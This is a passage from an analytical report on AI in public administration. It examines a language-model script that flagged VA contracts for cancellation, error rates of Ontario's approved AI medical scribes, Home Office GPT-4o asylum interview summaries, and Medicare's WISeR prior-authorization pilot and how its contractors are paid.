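| July 2025 | 1,667 | Contracts the VA told Congress it had terminated or was terminating; the inspector general found that 366 of them really were terminations |
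| September 2026 | 435 | Terminations the inspector general found among 2,210 contract actions |

The confusion arises partly because one contract can include many separate orders, and the VA sometimes ended only some of them (Mordowanec, 2026, *VA Urged by DOGE to Cut 435 Programs Last Year*). The VA also reversed some cancellations. The July figure wrongly counted about 1,300 orders that had ended normally, including orders for prosthetics, surgical implants and wheelchair ramps, according to *The $21 Billion Contract That Was Worth $74 Million* (Bureaucracy Times, 2026), a blog's account of the report. A VA official told the inspector general that DOGE representatives "wanted to claim credit for any contracts that ended".

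The blog's title refers to a false contract value that the VA gave Congress in May 2025. The VA said a single contract action was worth more than $21 billion, when the true figure was just over $74 million. The inspector general traced the inflated values to a tracking dashboard that miscalculated them and to officials who did not know contracting terms. Readers could easily mistake this error for the language model's work, but Lavingia's script, which had also produced made-up values, was not its source.

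The inspector general also reported that on 21 February 2025, VA officials received 1,049 contract actions to assess, clear with senior managers and report on in less than eleven hours, or about 95 an hour across the department. Some offices did not finish, and one director said that VA advisers and DOGE representatives ordered the terminations to go ahead regardless. This happened before the script existed, so it does not show how carefully anyone checked the script's list, but it makes the VA's description of its reviews as "careful and methodical" hard to accept for the whole period.

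Even so, Heckman (2026) reported in *VA's contracting crackdown gave some staff hours to do hundreds of reviews* that the terminations generally met the legal requirements. The VA sent Congress a corrected list in April 2026. The inspector general did not audit the list's accuracy, and the inspector general's report made no recommendations. The findings that Bureaucracy Times describes concern deadlines, lists and dollar values, and do not answer the senators' questions about AI. No published figure shows how many contracts the VA cancelled because the script had flagged them.

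### Why outsiders could examine the script

Lavingia published his code, including the prompt, on GitHub within about two weeks of starting work. He says he wanted other people to use and improve it, and that Musk approved its release. Some VA contractors who saw the code wrote to ask him why they had lost their contracts or how they could keep them.

Besides the prompt, ProPublica had the code and some of its early results, which a source supplied on an SD card, according to GIJN's *How ProPublica Exposed a Flawed AI Tool ‘Munching’ Hundreds of Veteran Contracts*. Reporters could then compare a contract with the model's justification for cancelling it, and check public records to see whether the VA had cancelled it. Lavingia also explained individual lines of the code on the record, but only after DOGE had dismissed him in May. He says the dismissal followed an interview he gave Fast Company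 about his work. The VA itself disclosed little of this, and another agency's script might never become public.

Someone reading only the prompt could have found the cut at 10,000 characters, the undefined terms and the conflicting instructions. But that reader would have been misled about audits, because they would have seen 17 protected categories and concluded that those contracts were safe. Only the outputs showed that the model had flagged many of them.

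The prompt and outputs could not show what happened after Lavingia handed over his list. VA employees told ProPublica that the process was so opaque they could not tell who made the final decision to end a particular contract.

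## AI-written medical notes in Ontario

Responsibility for an AI-written medical note in Ontario is clearer, at least formally, than it was for the VA's cancelled contracts. CPSO, the province's medical regulator, holds physicians accountable for everything in a patient's record. About 5,000 physicians in the province use AI scribes, according to officials cited in *Double Checking Doctor Notes*, an article by the law firm Gluckstein. The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* reported in May 2026 that all 20 suppliers on the province's approved list had submitted notes containing errors during testing before approval.

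### From conversation to signed note

An AI scribe first uses a speech-recognition model to transcribe the recorded conversation. A language model then uses the transcript, a prompt and usually a template to write a note under headings such as history, examination and plan. *For the record*, a review of these tools in dentistry and wider health care, treats the two steps as different kinds of work. A transcript should be faithful to what people said, while a note requires judgment about what is relevant and what is safe to leave out. The doctor is supposed to check the draft before signing it.

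Speech recognition can fail on unusual words. *Transforming Cardiology with AI* describes a clinic where the AI scribe turned the stomach drug pantoprazole into "plantenzorg", Dutch for plant care, and the heart drug nebivolol into a phrase meaning "patient reports no fun". Plausible mistakes are harder to spot than obvious ones like these. Glauser (2026) interviewed Nihal Haque, a geriatrician at an Ontario hospital, for *AI Scribes Move Quickly Into Canadian Care Settings*. Haque's scribe recorded that a patient who had two drinks a week did not drink at all, and Haque corrected the error.

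The language model can add errors even when the transcript is right. In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) gave three commercial scribes the same 142 consultations and collected 565 notes. One product received transcripts instead of audio, so it could not make transcription errors, yet 21.3% of its notes contained at least one confirmed error. It often omitted a diagnosis that the doctor had stated aloud. The other two products wrote up physical examinations for telephone consultations. In one call the doctor said an examination was impossible, but the note still described the patient's rash as an examination finding. Another note recorded a heart tracing as done when the doctor had not yet arranged it. When a patient's name was inaudible, one product called the patient "Gemzar", a brand of chemotherapy.

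### Where a wrong drug goes next

Suppose Nadia Roy, an invented school cleaner in Ontario, tells her doctor that she takes ibuprofen for menstrual cramps. The AI-drafted note instead lists nifedipine, a blood-pressure drug, and her doctor signs it without noticing the error. Fox and colleagues found the same drug substitution in one product's notes.

The note is now part of Roy's medical record, and another doctor may renew the nifedipine in good faith. The missing ibuprofen matters too, because a doctor who later considers a blood thinner would not see that Roy already takes a drug that raises the risk of bleeding. Clinics also use scribes to draft referrals and patient instructions (Pettigrew and Longhurst, 2026, *Patients should say no to AI “scribes” in Canadian health care*). If a specialist copies the drug list from Roy's referral, the specialist's record will match the first one and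 seem to confirm it.

Suppliers are adding automated form completion and billing support to scribes, according to Krista Balenko of Canada Health Infoway, a federally funded health technology body. She was speaking at the meeting described in the C.D. Howe Institute's *Scaling Up* (2026). If a form listed nifedipine, a disability insurer might conclude that Roy had concealed high blood pressure. An omission could harm her just as much. In one of Fox and colleagues' test consultations, the doctor told the patient not to go to work until the problem was sorted out, and the note left this out. If Roy's note had the same gap, a benefits office deciding whether she was fit to work would not see the advice, and she would have to dispute a record her own doctor had signed.

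### The test before approval

Supply Ontario, the province's purchasing agency, designed the competition in consultation with the health ministry, Ontario Health and OntarioMD. The resulting list of suppliers took effect in April 2025. Doctors may buy from it but don't have to.

Each bidder received the same two simulated recordings of consultations and sent back the notes its system generated. Medical professionals from OntarioMD and Ontario Health checked the notes against the conversations. The Auditor General reviewed the evaluators' comments on the 20 approved bidders but did not rerun the test.

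Nine of the 20 products produced notes with invented content. Evaluators found therapy referrals, orders for blood tests and the statement "no masses found", none of which had come up in the conversation. Twelve products recorded a different drug from the one the doctor had prescribed. Seventeen missed key details of the patient's mental health in at least one of the two conversations, and six of those missed them in both, which is why some accounts give the share with missing information as 85% and others as 30%.

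The drug errors by 12 of the 20 products do not imply that scribes get the drug wrong in 60% of notes, because all 20 processed the same recordings and a single drug name that was hard to make out could explain all 12 errors. Two notes are also far too few to judge any one product. A scribe that made a serious error in half its notes would still have a one-in-four chance of making none in two notes.

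The test showed that these kinds of error were common among the bidders, and that the evaluators had seen them before Supply Ontario approved the suppliers. The conditions favoured the bidders, who produced their notes offline. They signed a statement that they had not edited the notes, but nobody watched them work, so a bidder could have run each recording several times and submitted the best result.

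### Twenty points out of 530

Accuracy counted for very little in the scoring. It was worth 20 points of 530, or 3.8%, which the Auditor General rounds to 4%.

| What Supply Ontario scored | Maximum points | Share of total | Average of the 20 approved suppliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presence in Ontario | 159 | 30% | 136 |
| Privacy and legal controls, including 10 points for bias | 130 | 25% | 89 |
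| Security, including risk assessments and outside audits | 93 | 18% | 55 |
| Accepting the standard contract | 53 | 10% | 47 |
| Clinical format, such as templates and languages | 47 | 9% | 43 |
| Interface, training and pricing | 28 | 5% | 23 |
| Accuracy of the notes | 20 | 4% | 12 |

Bidders could earn nearly eight times as many points for having a base in Ontario as for writing accurate notes. They needed 371 points overall, with no minimum in any category, so a bidder that scored zero for accuracy, security and bias could still have qualified with 407.

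Supply Ontario rejected the recommendation to give accuracy, security and bias more weight, arguing that the mandatory requirements in an earlier stage also had to be counted. However, bidders passed that stage by declaring that they met the requirements, so it could not have screened out a supplier that overrated its own product. The agency did agree to set minimum scores in future, require bias test results, and consider live demonstrations.

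Eleven of the 20 approved suppliers submitted no independent security report or certificate. Five submitted neither a threat risk assessment, which looks for weaknesses an attacker could use, nor a privacy impact assessment. These gaps do not prove that any product was insecure, because the rules let bidders give a later date for supplying documents, and all of them declared that they had the paperwork. But Supply Ontario also took suppliers' word that they kept patient data in Canada. It asked them to describe how they controlled bias, for instance when a patient has an accent, but did not ask for evidence.

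Danyaal Raza and Sheryl Spithoff, two Ontario family doctors who use scribes themselves, consider this reliance on suppliers' claims a more important finding than the hallucinations. In their Healthy Debate article *If AI scribes were the test run, Supply Ontario has lessons*, they point out that physicians had been assured that approved scribes met provincial requirements. A doctor can correct a wrong drug name but has no practical way to inspect a supplier's servers.

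Having no official list may be worse, though. In September 2024, before the list existed, an unapproved transcription tool recorded patient information at an Ontario hospital meeting and automatically sent its notes to current and former staff.

### Errors with real patients

Stephen Crawford, the minister responsible for procurement, replied that the hallucinations had occurred while officials were reviewing the products and not in "operational use with doctors", according to Canadian HR Reporter's *AI systems for Ontario doctors hallucinate*. He was correct, because the audit did not examine notes from clinics. But the province then recommended the suppliers in the test, and doctors elsewhere have found the same kinds of error in their own patients' notes.

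*Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence. In July and August 2024, 31 physicians at the University of California, Davis, used an AI scribe for 7,545 notes and rated 356 of the drafts, usually within hours of the visit. They found omissions in 18% of the rated drafts, hallucinations in 11.5%, and real information that was misattributed or misplaced in 9.3%. Two-thirds of the rated drafts had no faults.

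The physicians also rated the harm each error could do if uncorrected, from 0 to 5. Most errors scored 3 or less, but 19 drafts (5.3%) contained one rated 4 or 5. One draft contained an instruction for a patient with ankle pain to start taking aspirin, which was not the plan. Another contained a false statement that the patient had diabetes, and a third contained a mistaken instruction to stay on the current dose of metformin, a diabetes drug. If the rated drafts were typical, about 400 of the 7,545 would have contained an error this serious. The physicians were volunteers who judged their own visits from memory, without recordings, so they may have missed some omissions.

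Critics of the audit stressed that doctors must review every note. "Every serious deployment assumes clinician review," said Will Falk, a health care consultant, in Canadian Healthcare Technology's *Ontario AG finds flaws in AI scribes* (2026). Review does prevent some harm. The cardiologists whose scribe wrote about plant care once caught the line "Advice: continue chemotherapy" in a draft, after a patient had talked about past cancer treatment. They were not treating the cancer and had given no such advice.

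Reports like this can only include errors that someone noticed. Officials also said that they knew of no patient harmed by a scribe in Ontario, but a patient harmed by a wrong drug on their list may never learn how it got there. In the 960 notes from Davis with records of edits, doctors changed a median of 9% of the words and left 14.9% of the notes exactly as the software wrote them. Many of the unedited notes may have needed no changes. Individual doctors' averages ranged from 1.9% of words changed to 69.3%, and Taylor and colleagues did not measure how many serious errors remained after doctors signed the notes.

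Ontario's doctors received guidelines on checking notes, but the province did not require AI scribes to make doctors confirm that they had checked them. Supply Ontario has agreed to examine whether future contracts could require this. A confirmation button would record the doctor's claim to have read the note, but people who do read a draft still miss errors, partly because of automation bias. Shelley Spence, the Auditor General, asked her own doctor to look at the transcript after her appointment.

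### Whether newer products are better

Falk and Henry Li, an emergency physician in Edmonton, also objected that the tests used products from 2024 and that the technology had improved since. It probably has, but Fox and colleagues collected their notes in June and August 2026 and still found confirmed errors in 31.3% of them. The errors included a paracetamol dose recorded as half of what was prescribed and an aspirin allergy invented for a patient with chest pain whose answer about allergies was inaudible. The false allergy could lead a hospital to withhold aspirin during a heart attack.

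None of the three scribes had access to a patient record, which in a clinic might have supplied the name, sex and date. The share falls to 24.8% when errors of identity and date are excluded. Fox and colleagues do not name the products, so the figures cannot be applied to Ontario's list. They also used recorded and scripted consultations, including UK recordings with actors as patients, so the figures are not rates for ordinary clinics.

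The figures also depend heavily on what counts as an error. Fox and colleagues used one AI model to propose errors and two models from different companies to try to refute each one, with a third to settle disagreements. Doctors who checked samples upheld 32 of 33 confirmed errors. But when the researchers gave one of the models a more lenient instruction, the share of proposed errors it accepted rose from 9.3% to 79%. Depending on the standard, between 28% and 97% of a sample of notes contained an error.

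Error rates also depend on whether errors are counted per sentence or per note, so a supplier and a critic could truthfully cite very different figures for the same system. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* cites a study by Asgari and colleagues that found hallucinations in 1.47% of sentences, 44% of them serious enough to affect diagnosis or treatment. That sounds far better than one note in three, but if a note has 30 sentences and hallucinations fall at random, about 36% of notes would contain at least one.

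Doctors' own notes also contain errors, so it is fair to compare AI notes with them. UW Medicine's *AI scribe tools produce lower quality medical notes compared to human clinicians* (2026) describes a US Veterans Health Administration study, led by Ashok Reddy, in which 11 AI scribes and 18 human clinicians wrote notes from the same five recorded visits. Raters who did not know which notes were which preferred the human ones in every case. Some recordings included accents, masks or background noise, according to NEJM Clinician. The widest gap was for a noisy visit about back pain, where human notes averaged 43.8 out of 50 and AI notes 20.3, according to epocrates.

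The people in that study may have taken more care than a tired doctor does at the end of a clinic. But a scribe company's comparison, cited by Fox and colleagues, also favoured human notes, finding hallucinations in 31% of the company's AI notes and 20% of physicians' notes for the same visits. Both studies compared the software's drafts with human work. A comparison between notes that doctors wrote themselves and AI drafts that doctors had corrected and signed would be more useful for patients.

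The age of the tested products is a better reason to test again than to dismiss the audit. Fox and colleagues could not obtain a version number for any of the three scribes, so a clinic may not know when its product has changed. A test from 2024 is weak evidence about a product in late 2026, and so is the approval that Supply Ontario based on that test.

### How much time doctors save

With a scribe, Haque gets home half an hour earlier and can look at patients instead of a laptop. Canada Health Infoway offered funded scribe licences to 10,000 primary care clinicians, and more than 10,000 registered within two weeks. About three-quarters of the clinicians in its programme later reported saving time.

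Measured time savings are smaller than many personal accounts suggest. *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025) reports a trial that randomly assigned 238 physicians to one of two scribes or to neither. Physicians with access to Nabla cut their time writing notes by 9.5% compared with the control group, while those with Microsoft's DAX Copilot showed no significant change. Physicians used the scribes in only about 30% of visits, so the effect in those visits may have been larger. Burnout measures improved with both products, though the researchers want larger trials to confirm this. Physicians reported clinically significant inaccuracies "occasionally", and the trial recorded one mild adverse event.

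Rotenstein and colleagues followed 8,581 clinicians at five US academic centres, 1,809 of whom adopted AI scribes. Adopters spent 16 fewer minutes on documentation per eight hours of scheduled patient care, according to Becker's *How much are AI scribes actually cutting down EHR time?*, but did not significantly reduce their work on records outside office hours. Emergency doctors in *Ambient AI Scribes and Emergency Department Documentation Burden* saved more, about 73 seconds per patient, or 24 minutes over a shift with 20 patients. Neither study assigned scribes at random, so the clinicians who chose to use them may have differed from the others.

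Saving doctors time does not necessarily shorten patients' waits. In the Infoway programme, only about a fifth of the clinicians who saved time, or roughly 15% of all participants, used it to see or take on more patients. About half of those who saved time spent it on other clinical or administrative work. The time savings could still be worthwhile if they keep exhausted family doctors from leaving.

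Careful checking also uses up some of the time a scribe saves. ReachMD's *AI Scribes Linked to Modest EHR Time Reductions* (2026) points out that Rotenstein and colleagues did not assess the quality of the notes. The 16-minute saving they reported could therefore include time doctors saved by reading drafts less closely than they should have.

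## AI summaries in UK asylum decisions

Caseworkers at the Home Office, the British interior ministry, decide whether people who claim asylum may stay in the UK as refugees. They now have two tools built on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. Asylum Policy Search answers questions about conditions in a claimant's home country, and every caseworker who decides claims has had it since July 2025. Asylum Case Summarisation turns the transcript of a claimant's interview into a short summary, and went into general use on 27 April 2026. The claimant never sees the summary. A caseworker may read it long after the interview, whereas an Ontario doctor who checks an AI scribe's draft has just had the conversation it describes.

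The Home Office has publicly said only that it uses "a Large Language Model". The model's name comes from *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, which Open Rights Group, a British digital rights organisation, published in October 2026 after a six-month investigation.

### How a summary can change a decision

To qualify as a refugee, a person must have a well-founded fear of persecution. The caseworker therefore has to examine what the claimant said and what is known about their country, and there is now an AI tool for each task.

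Suppose a teacher named Samuel Adeyo fled his country after organising a strike. On page 11 of a 52-page transcript, he says the police held him for four days. On page 38, he explains that his cousin bribed a guard to let him out at night, so he has no release papers and the police still want him. The summary reads "detained for four days, then released".

The caseworker asks the policy tool how the police treat people they have released. Its answer, that such people rarely have further trouble, is accurate, but the caseworker has asked the wrong question. The refusal letter states that Adeyo has no release papers and has not shown that the police are still looking for him. A person made the decision and no software recommended a refusal, but the decision relied on an error in the summary.

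A caseworker who read page 38 would catch the mistake. Illingworth (2026) points out in *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews* that claimants may correct the record of their interview but are not allowed to see the summary, so Adeyo could not catch it himself. He could appeal, but he would probably assume that the caseworker had misread the transcript.

### The Home Office's pilot

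The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) describes small trials of both tools between May and December 2024. The summarising tool had two eight-week trials, with 60 caseworkers using it in the first and 45 in the second. In each trial, 15 others worked without it. Participants logged 334 cases with the tool and 95 without. Caseworkers with summaries spent 23 minutes (32%) less on each transcript, which implies a reading time of about 49 minutes, compared with 72 without summaries. In a separate trial with 50 users, the policy tool saved 37 minutes a case. Participants reported the data themselves, and the Home Office chose their offices because they were available, not because they were typical.

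Technical specialists checked every summary before a caseworker could use it and removed 9% as inaccurate or incomplete. Caseworkers handled those cases in the usual way. Of the people who used the remaining summaries, 23% were not fully confident in them. That matches six of the 26 survey respondents, so it is weak evidence about caseworkers in general. In the same survey, 77% said the summary helped them understand a case quickly, while 42% said it contained the right amount of information. For the policy tool, the Home Office published how confident users felt but no measured error rate.

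Reviewers who sampled the finished decisions found similar quality with and without summaries. This is the Home Office's best evidence that the tool does no harm, but specialists had already screened the summaries used in the trial, and they screen hardly any of the summaries that caseworkers now receive. With only 95 comparison cases, the trial could also have missed a small rise in wrong decisions. The Home Office warned that the numbers were too small to test fully for differences between groups of claimants, and recommended a full evaluation after rollout.

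### Error rates in live use

Home Office experts checked 203 summaries between April and July 2026 and failed 22% of them at a first assessment, according to Electronic Immigration Network's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools*. A second assessment covered 56 summaries and failed 30, or 15% of the whole sample. Open Rights Group compares both percentages with the pilot's 9% and concludes that the tool makes more errors in live use.

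The comparison is not exact, because the experts used a different standard. Illingworth, who read some of the Home Office's disclosures, reports that a summary now fails if experts judge it "not useful as a case-orientation aid" or give it 2 or less for factual consistency. They also score its relevance, which covers whether it left out the most important facts, but a low relevance score cannot fail it. Adeyo's summary might therefore pass. In this respect the live standard is more lenient than the pilot's, which makes the higher failure rate more worrying. But the experts could also judge summaries "not useful" that the pilot's specialists would have let through. Chance might explain part of the gap between 9% and 15%, but it could hardly explain the gap between 9% and 22%.

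Open Rights Group also estimates that the experts checked 0.3% of the summaries produced in those months. The Home Office has not disclosed how many summaries the tool wrote, so the group assumed about 70,000, from an average of 17,515 cases a month over four months. That total looks high, because the tool was in general use for only about three of those months and the backlog of undecided claims had fallen below 50,000 by November 2025. If the tool wrote only 20,000 summaries, the experts checked 1% of them.

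Checking 0.3% or 1% of summaries is too little to protect individual claimants. If the tool wrote 10,000 summaries, 9% of them faulty, and experts checked 0.3% at random, they would check 30 and could expect about three of those to be faulty. The other 897 or so faulty summaries would reach caseworkers unchecked by an expert. A 1% sample would include about nine faulty summaries.

A small sample can give a fair estimate of the overall error rate, but it is much less useful for finding where the errors cluster. If the experts chose their 203 summaries at random, the true failure rate at the first assessment is probably between 17% and 28%. But if 2% of claimants speak a particular language, only about four of the summaries will be theirs. Open Rights Group's *Automating the Hostile Environment* (2026) warns of more inaccuracy and misinterpretation when the model summarises interviews with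 people whose first language is not English. A sample of this size can neither confirm nor rule that out for any one language.

Caseworkers can report bad summaries to an email inbox, which received seven reports in four months. If close to 22% of summaries are faulty, caseworkers are either missing most of the faults or not reporting them. The policy tool gets even less checking. Ministers told Parliament in April 2026 that experts were still testing it, but by August the testing had stopped.

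Open Rights Group also disputes the promised efficiency. From April 2026, the Home Office made about 42% fewer initial decisions a month than in the same period of 2025, and the average time from interview to decision rose by 29%. These figures suggest that saving minutes on each transcript has not been enough to speed up the system, but they don't show that the tool slowed decisions down, because staffing and the mix of cases may also have changed.

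### The government's answer

Ministers' main defence is that officials make the decisions. *Asylum* (Norris, 2026), a written answer to Parliament by the minister then responsible, stated that caseworkers cannot use the tool to decide a claim and must read all the evidence first. A Home Office spokesperson told WIRED in October that the tools only help with "navigating interview records and policy information" and "cannot be used in isolation", according to Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026). Caseworkers can still read the full transcript, and anyone who uses the policy tool is supposed to open the full country document too.

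If caseworkers follow these rules carefully, the omission in Adeyo's summary should do no damage. But the 23 minutes that the tool saved in the pilot came out of the time spent reviewing transcripts. Illingworth slightly overstates the problem in arguing that the tool saves time only to the extent that the summary replaces the record. Caseworkers in the pilot said the summary refreshed their memory, and someone who already knows the outline of a story can read 50 pages faster without skipping any. Some will also remember the interview because they conducted it.

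Even so, the Home Office has published nothing on how much of the transcript caseworkers read once they have a summary. A duty to read all the evidence does not require caseworkers to compare the summary with it, and Alsherif and Deen (2026) note in *AI in Asylum Decisions*, a briefing from Open Rights Group and SOAS University of London, that no rule does. The comparison would have been slow in the pilot, because the designers had left page references out of the summaries to keep the tool simple. The Home Office's routine quality checks cover whether caseworkers considered every document in the file, but not the summary itself.

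Caseworkers under pressure are less likely to read carefully. *An inspection of asylum casework* (Tuckett, 2026), the official inspector's report on the period just before the summaries went live, found that 84% of surveyed caseworkers thought senior managers put quantity first, while 2% thought they put quality first. Caseworkers were leaving at a rate of 42% a year, typically after about 11 months, so many had little experience to help them judge a summary. Inspectors also found that staff had used ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot inappropriately in interviews and decision letters. The Home Office had not approved either for that work, and any errors they caused should not count against the two official tools. The inspectors' only comment on the policy tool was that its effectiveness and reliability "were varied".

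The same inspection found that many decisions were already poor. Inspectors calculated that only 54% of decisions sampled in the year to October 2025 met the Home Office's quality standard, while the Home Office put the figure at 62%. Another 40% were unsatisfactory but probably reached the right outcome, and 6% got the lowest grade, mainly because the outcome was probably wrong. Inspectors found that caseworkers overlooked important facts even when no software was involved. A good summary might draw their attention to such facts, so the tool could conceivably improve decisions. The Home Office would have to compare decisions made with unscreened summaries against decisions made without summaries to find out.

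### The legal opinion

In March 2026, shortly before the summaries went live, barristers Robin Allen KC, Dee Masters and Joshua Jackson concluded in a legal opinion for Open Rights Group that the Home Office's use of the tools was likely to be unlawful. The group announced the opinion in *Home Office use of AI in asylum cases likely to be unlawful*.

*The Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools by Government* (2026), an opinion published by Open Rights Group, bases much of its argument on the difference between finding text and writing it. An index of Adeyo's transcript would direct the caseworker to page 38 and leave his own words intact. The tools instead write new text, which may leave out something crucial. The opinion found no public sign that the Home Office had considered whether a simpler method could save the same time.

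The barristers see several possible breaches of the law. Public bodies must make reasonable enquiries before they act, and the Home Office risks failing in this duty if it does not adequately measure the tools' accuracy, bias and effect on decisions. A caseworker who relies on a summary at the expense of the transcript may overlook facts that the law requires them to weigh, which could make their decision-making irrational even if the outcome were right. Because many claimants say they would face torture if sent home, human rights law demands a particularly rigorous assessment. The opinion also raises concerns under equality and data protection law.

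The Home Office replied, in The Independent's *Home Office use of AI in asylum cases could be unlawful*, that AI will not decide asylum claims. The barristers were concerned about what caseworkers read before deciding, and had not said that AI would make the decisions. But several of their conclusions apply only if caseworkers rely on the summaries and the safeguards are inadequate. The dispute therefore depends largely on whether caseworkers still read transcripts properly, and the barristers doubted that the Home Office had the technical means or the audits to know.

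Open Rights Group, which campaigns for a ban on AI in immigration decisions, commissioned this legal opinion, so the opinion's selection and interpretation of the evidence deserve some caution. It also lacks the authority of a court ruling. The counts are harder to dismiss because they come mostly from ministers' letters and official replies to freedom of information requests.

### What claimants and outsiders can find out

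Claimants can hardly challenge a tool if they don't know the Home Office used it on their case. In another parliamentary answer, Norris said that the department releases no "process and/or tooling details" to claimants and that introducing AI had not changed this. Anna Turley, who succeeded Norris as minister, confirmed in August that claimants "are not specifically told".

The Home Office has also refused to publish its prompts. ProPublica could read the instructions that the DOGE engineer gave the model about veterans' contracts, and trace some bad results to bad wording. Nobody outside the Home Office can check whether the asylum prompt includes an instruction to record, for instance, how a claimant got out of custody. The department turned down an information request about how it had evaluated the pilots, and the UK's information regulator, the ICO, upheld the refusal in *Secretary of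 State for the Home Department (Home Office)* (2026). Neither tool appears on the government's public register of algorithms, though the Home Office says it is completing its entries retrospectively.

According to Norris, when the Home Office was asked whether it had used the government's AI Playbook, which sets standards for departments, it replied that its pilots predated the Playbook. The Playbook was published in February 2025, after the pilots but before either tool was fully rolled out.

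GPT-4o is old by late-2026 standards, and a newer model would probably make fewer mistakes. The Home Office could also add page references, which would make the remaining mistakes easier to find. But as with Ontario's scribes, a new version would need new tests, and claimants still could not correct summaries they cannot see.

The Home Office has promised to publish updated evaluations. Bot Mutiny, citing WIRED, reports that the borders inspector may also investigate and has asked Open Rights Group for more information while choosing next year's topics. The inspector's staff examined 102 asylum cases for the last inspection. They could check whether errors in the summaries are reaching the decision letters by comparing the transcript, summary and letter in a similar number of cases.

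## AI in Medicare's approval of treatment

In six US states, private companies that use AI now decide whether Medicare will pay for certain treatments. The companies earn money only when they refuse payment. Medicare is the federal health insurance programme for people who are 65 or older or have disabilities. The pilot, called the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction Model (WISeR), began on 1 January 2026 in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington.

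Prior authorization is approval that a provider must seek from a payer before a treatment to be sure of payment. Private insurers use it routinely, including those that run Medicare Advantage plans, the private alternative to traditional Medicare. *Examining the Potential Impact of Medicare's New WISeR Model* (2026), from the health policy research group KFF, notes that virtually all Medicare Advantage members need it for some services, whereas traditional Medicare has rarely required it. Prior authorization is one of the few ways a payer can limit wasteful treatment, but it can also delay or block treatment that a patient needs. In 2022 a government inspector general found that Medicare Advantage insurers routinely used it to deny care that met Medicare's coverage rules, according to Bloomberg Government's *Medicare AI Pilot Program's Lack of Details Worries Critics* (2026).

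WISeR applies to 13 services that the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, considers prone to fraud or misuse. They include steroid injections for back pain, surgery to fuse bones in the neck, implanted nerve stimulators, and skin substitutes for wounds that do not heal. KFF calculated that about 207,500 people in the six states received at least one of the services on CMS's original list in 2024.

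### The path of a request

Suppose a 71-year-old Medicare patient needs a steroid injection in her spine. Under CMS's *WISeR Participant Guide* (2026), her clinic can either ask for authorization in advance or treat her first and submit a claim, which the state's WISeR contractor will review before Medicare pays.

If the clinic asks in advance, the contractor first checks the patient and billing details. If a number is wrong, it can dismiss the request without considering whether Pike needs the injection. It then uses software and clinicians to compare her records with Medicare's coverage rules. CMS expects an answer within three days, or two if waiting could endanger her life or health. An approval lasts 120 days. The contractor can refuse only after a clinician has reviewed the request and confirmed that it does not meet the rules, and the refusal letter must explain the decision in detail.

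The clinic can resubmit the request any number of times, and can ask to discuss it with a clinician who has relevant expertise. It cannot yet file a formal Medicare appeal because there is no claim to appeal. To appeal, it would first have to give Pike the injection and bill Medicare, which is certain to deny the claim. If the clinic will not take that risk, it has to keep resubmitting the request while she waits.

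CMS told contractors to exempt providers from the process if they submit at least ten requests and have 90% of them approved, and allowed contractors to set a lower threshold. Virtix Health, the contractor in Washington, chose 80%, according to its *WISeR Model*.

### What the software does

Jeremy Friese, chief executive of Humata Health, the Oklahoma contractor, told Bloomberg Government that the company's computers can approve a request but never refuse one. A doctor or nurse makes the final decision on the rest. Friese also said the software gives an "immediate yes" in 88% of cases in which the clinical data supports approval, according to KFF Health News' *Medicare's AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays*. The figure excludes cases in which the data did not support approval, so it is not Humata's approval rate for all requests.

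Neither statement reveals whether Humata uses a language model, and both Friese and CMS declined to disclose how its algorithm works. Genzeon, the New Jersey contractor, has described its system in more detail. According to TechTarget's *Meet the 6 vendors participating in the CMS WISeR Model*, the system uses simple automation for intake and "agentic AI" to summarise clinical records, compare them with guidelines and sort cases by complexity. Agentic AI usually means a language model that carries out several steps of a task by itself, so Genzeon probably uses one, although the description does not name a model. If the system's summary of Pike's records left out a treatment she had already tried, the clinician could refuse her because of that omission, as a British caseworker might refuse an asylum claimant because of a gap in a summary.

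Most of what outsiders know about the contractors comes from a lawsuit. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital rights group, sued CMS in March 2026 for records about the programme. According to EFF's page on the case, the records it has since obtained include applications from 66 companies, among them the six that CMS chose. The applications describe what the companies proposed to do, so they do not show what software handled a particular request after the launch. Public accounts of the trouble at the contractors in Arizona, Ohio and Washington do not identify any language model. It is therefore unclear how many of the six give their clinicians a language model's summary or recommendation before a refusal.

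Each company runs its own system. A Medicare lobbyist told Bloomberg Government that this could produce different results in different states, even though Medicare's national coverage rules are the same.

### How contractors earn their money

CMS's guide sets the payment for each refusal with a formula:

pay = 25% × regional benchmark × (1 − discount) × quality multiplier

The regional benchmark is what Medicare typically pays for the treatment in that area, and it represents the cost avoided by refusing it. The discount removes savings that Medicare would have made anyway. It equals the share of claims for that service that Medicare denied as medically unnecessary in the same state in 2025. The quality multiplier is 100%, 95% or 90%, depending on how the contractor scores on measures such as timeliness and accuracy. The guide sets the contractors' share at 25%. Fierce Healthcare's *Nonprofit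 Electronic Frontier Foundation sues CMS over AI prior authorization demonstration* reported an earlier EFF estimate of up to 20%.

Suppose the benchmark for Pike's injection is $800 and the discount is 5%. A refusal then earns the contractor 0.25 × $800 × 0.95 = $190 with a top quality score and $171 with the worst possible one. An approval earns nothing. KFF put the average Medicare payment for nerve stimulator services at $17,200 in 2024. At that price, with the same discount and a top quality score, a refusal would earn about $4,085.

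The contractor loses its whole payment for a refusal if the clinic resubmits the request within 120 days and wins approval, or if a later appeal succeeds. CMS takes back any payment it has already made. A contractor also cannot collect twice by refusing the same request again within that period. But it keeps its payment for a wrong refusal unless someone contests the refusal and wins.

If *c* is the chance that the clinic contests the refusal and *w* is its chance of winning, the contractor can expect to earn:

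$190 × (1 − *c* × *w*)

Suppose Pike has a strong case, so that *w* is 80%. If clinics contest one in ten refusals like hers, the contractor earns $174.80 on average. If they contest half, it earns $114. If they contest every one, it still earns $38, minus the cost of the extra reviews. Patients whose clinics are too busy to resubmit are therefore the most profitable to refuse, whether or not they need the treatment.

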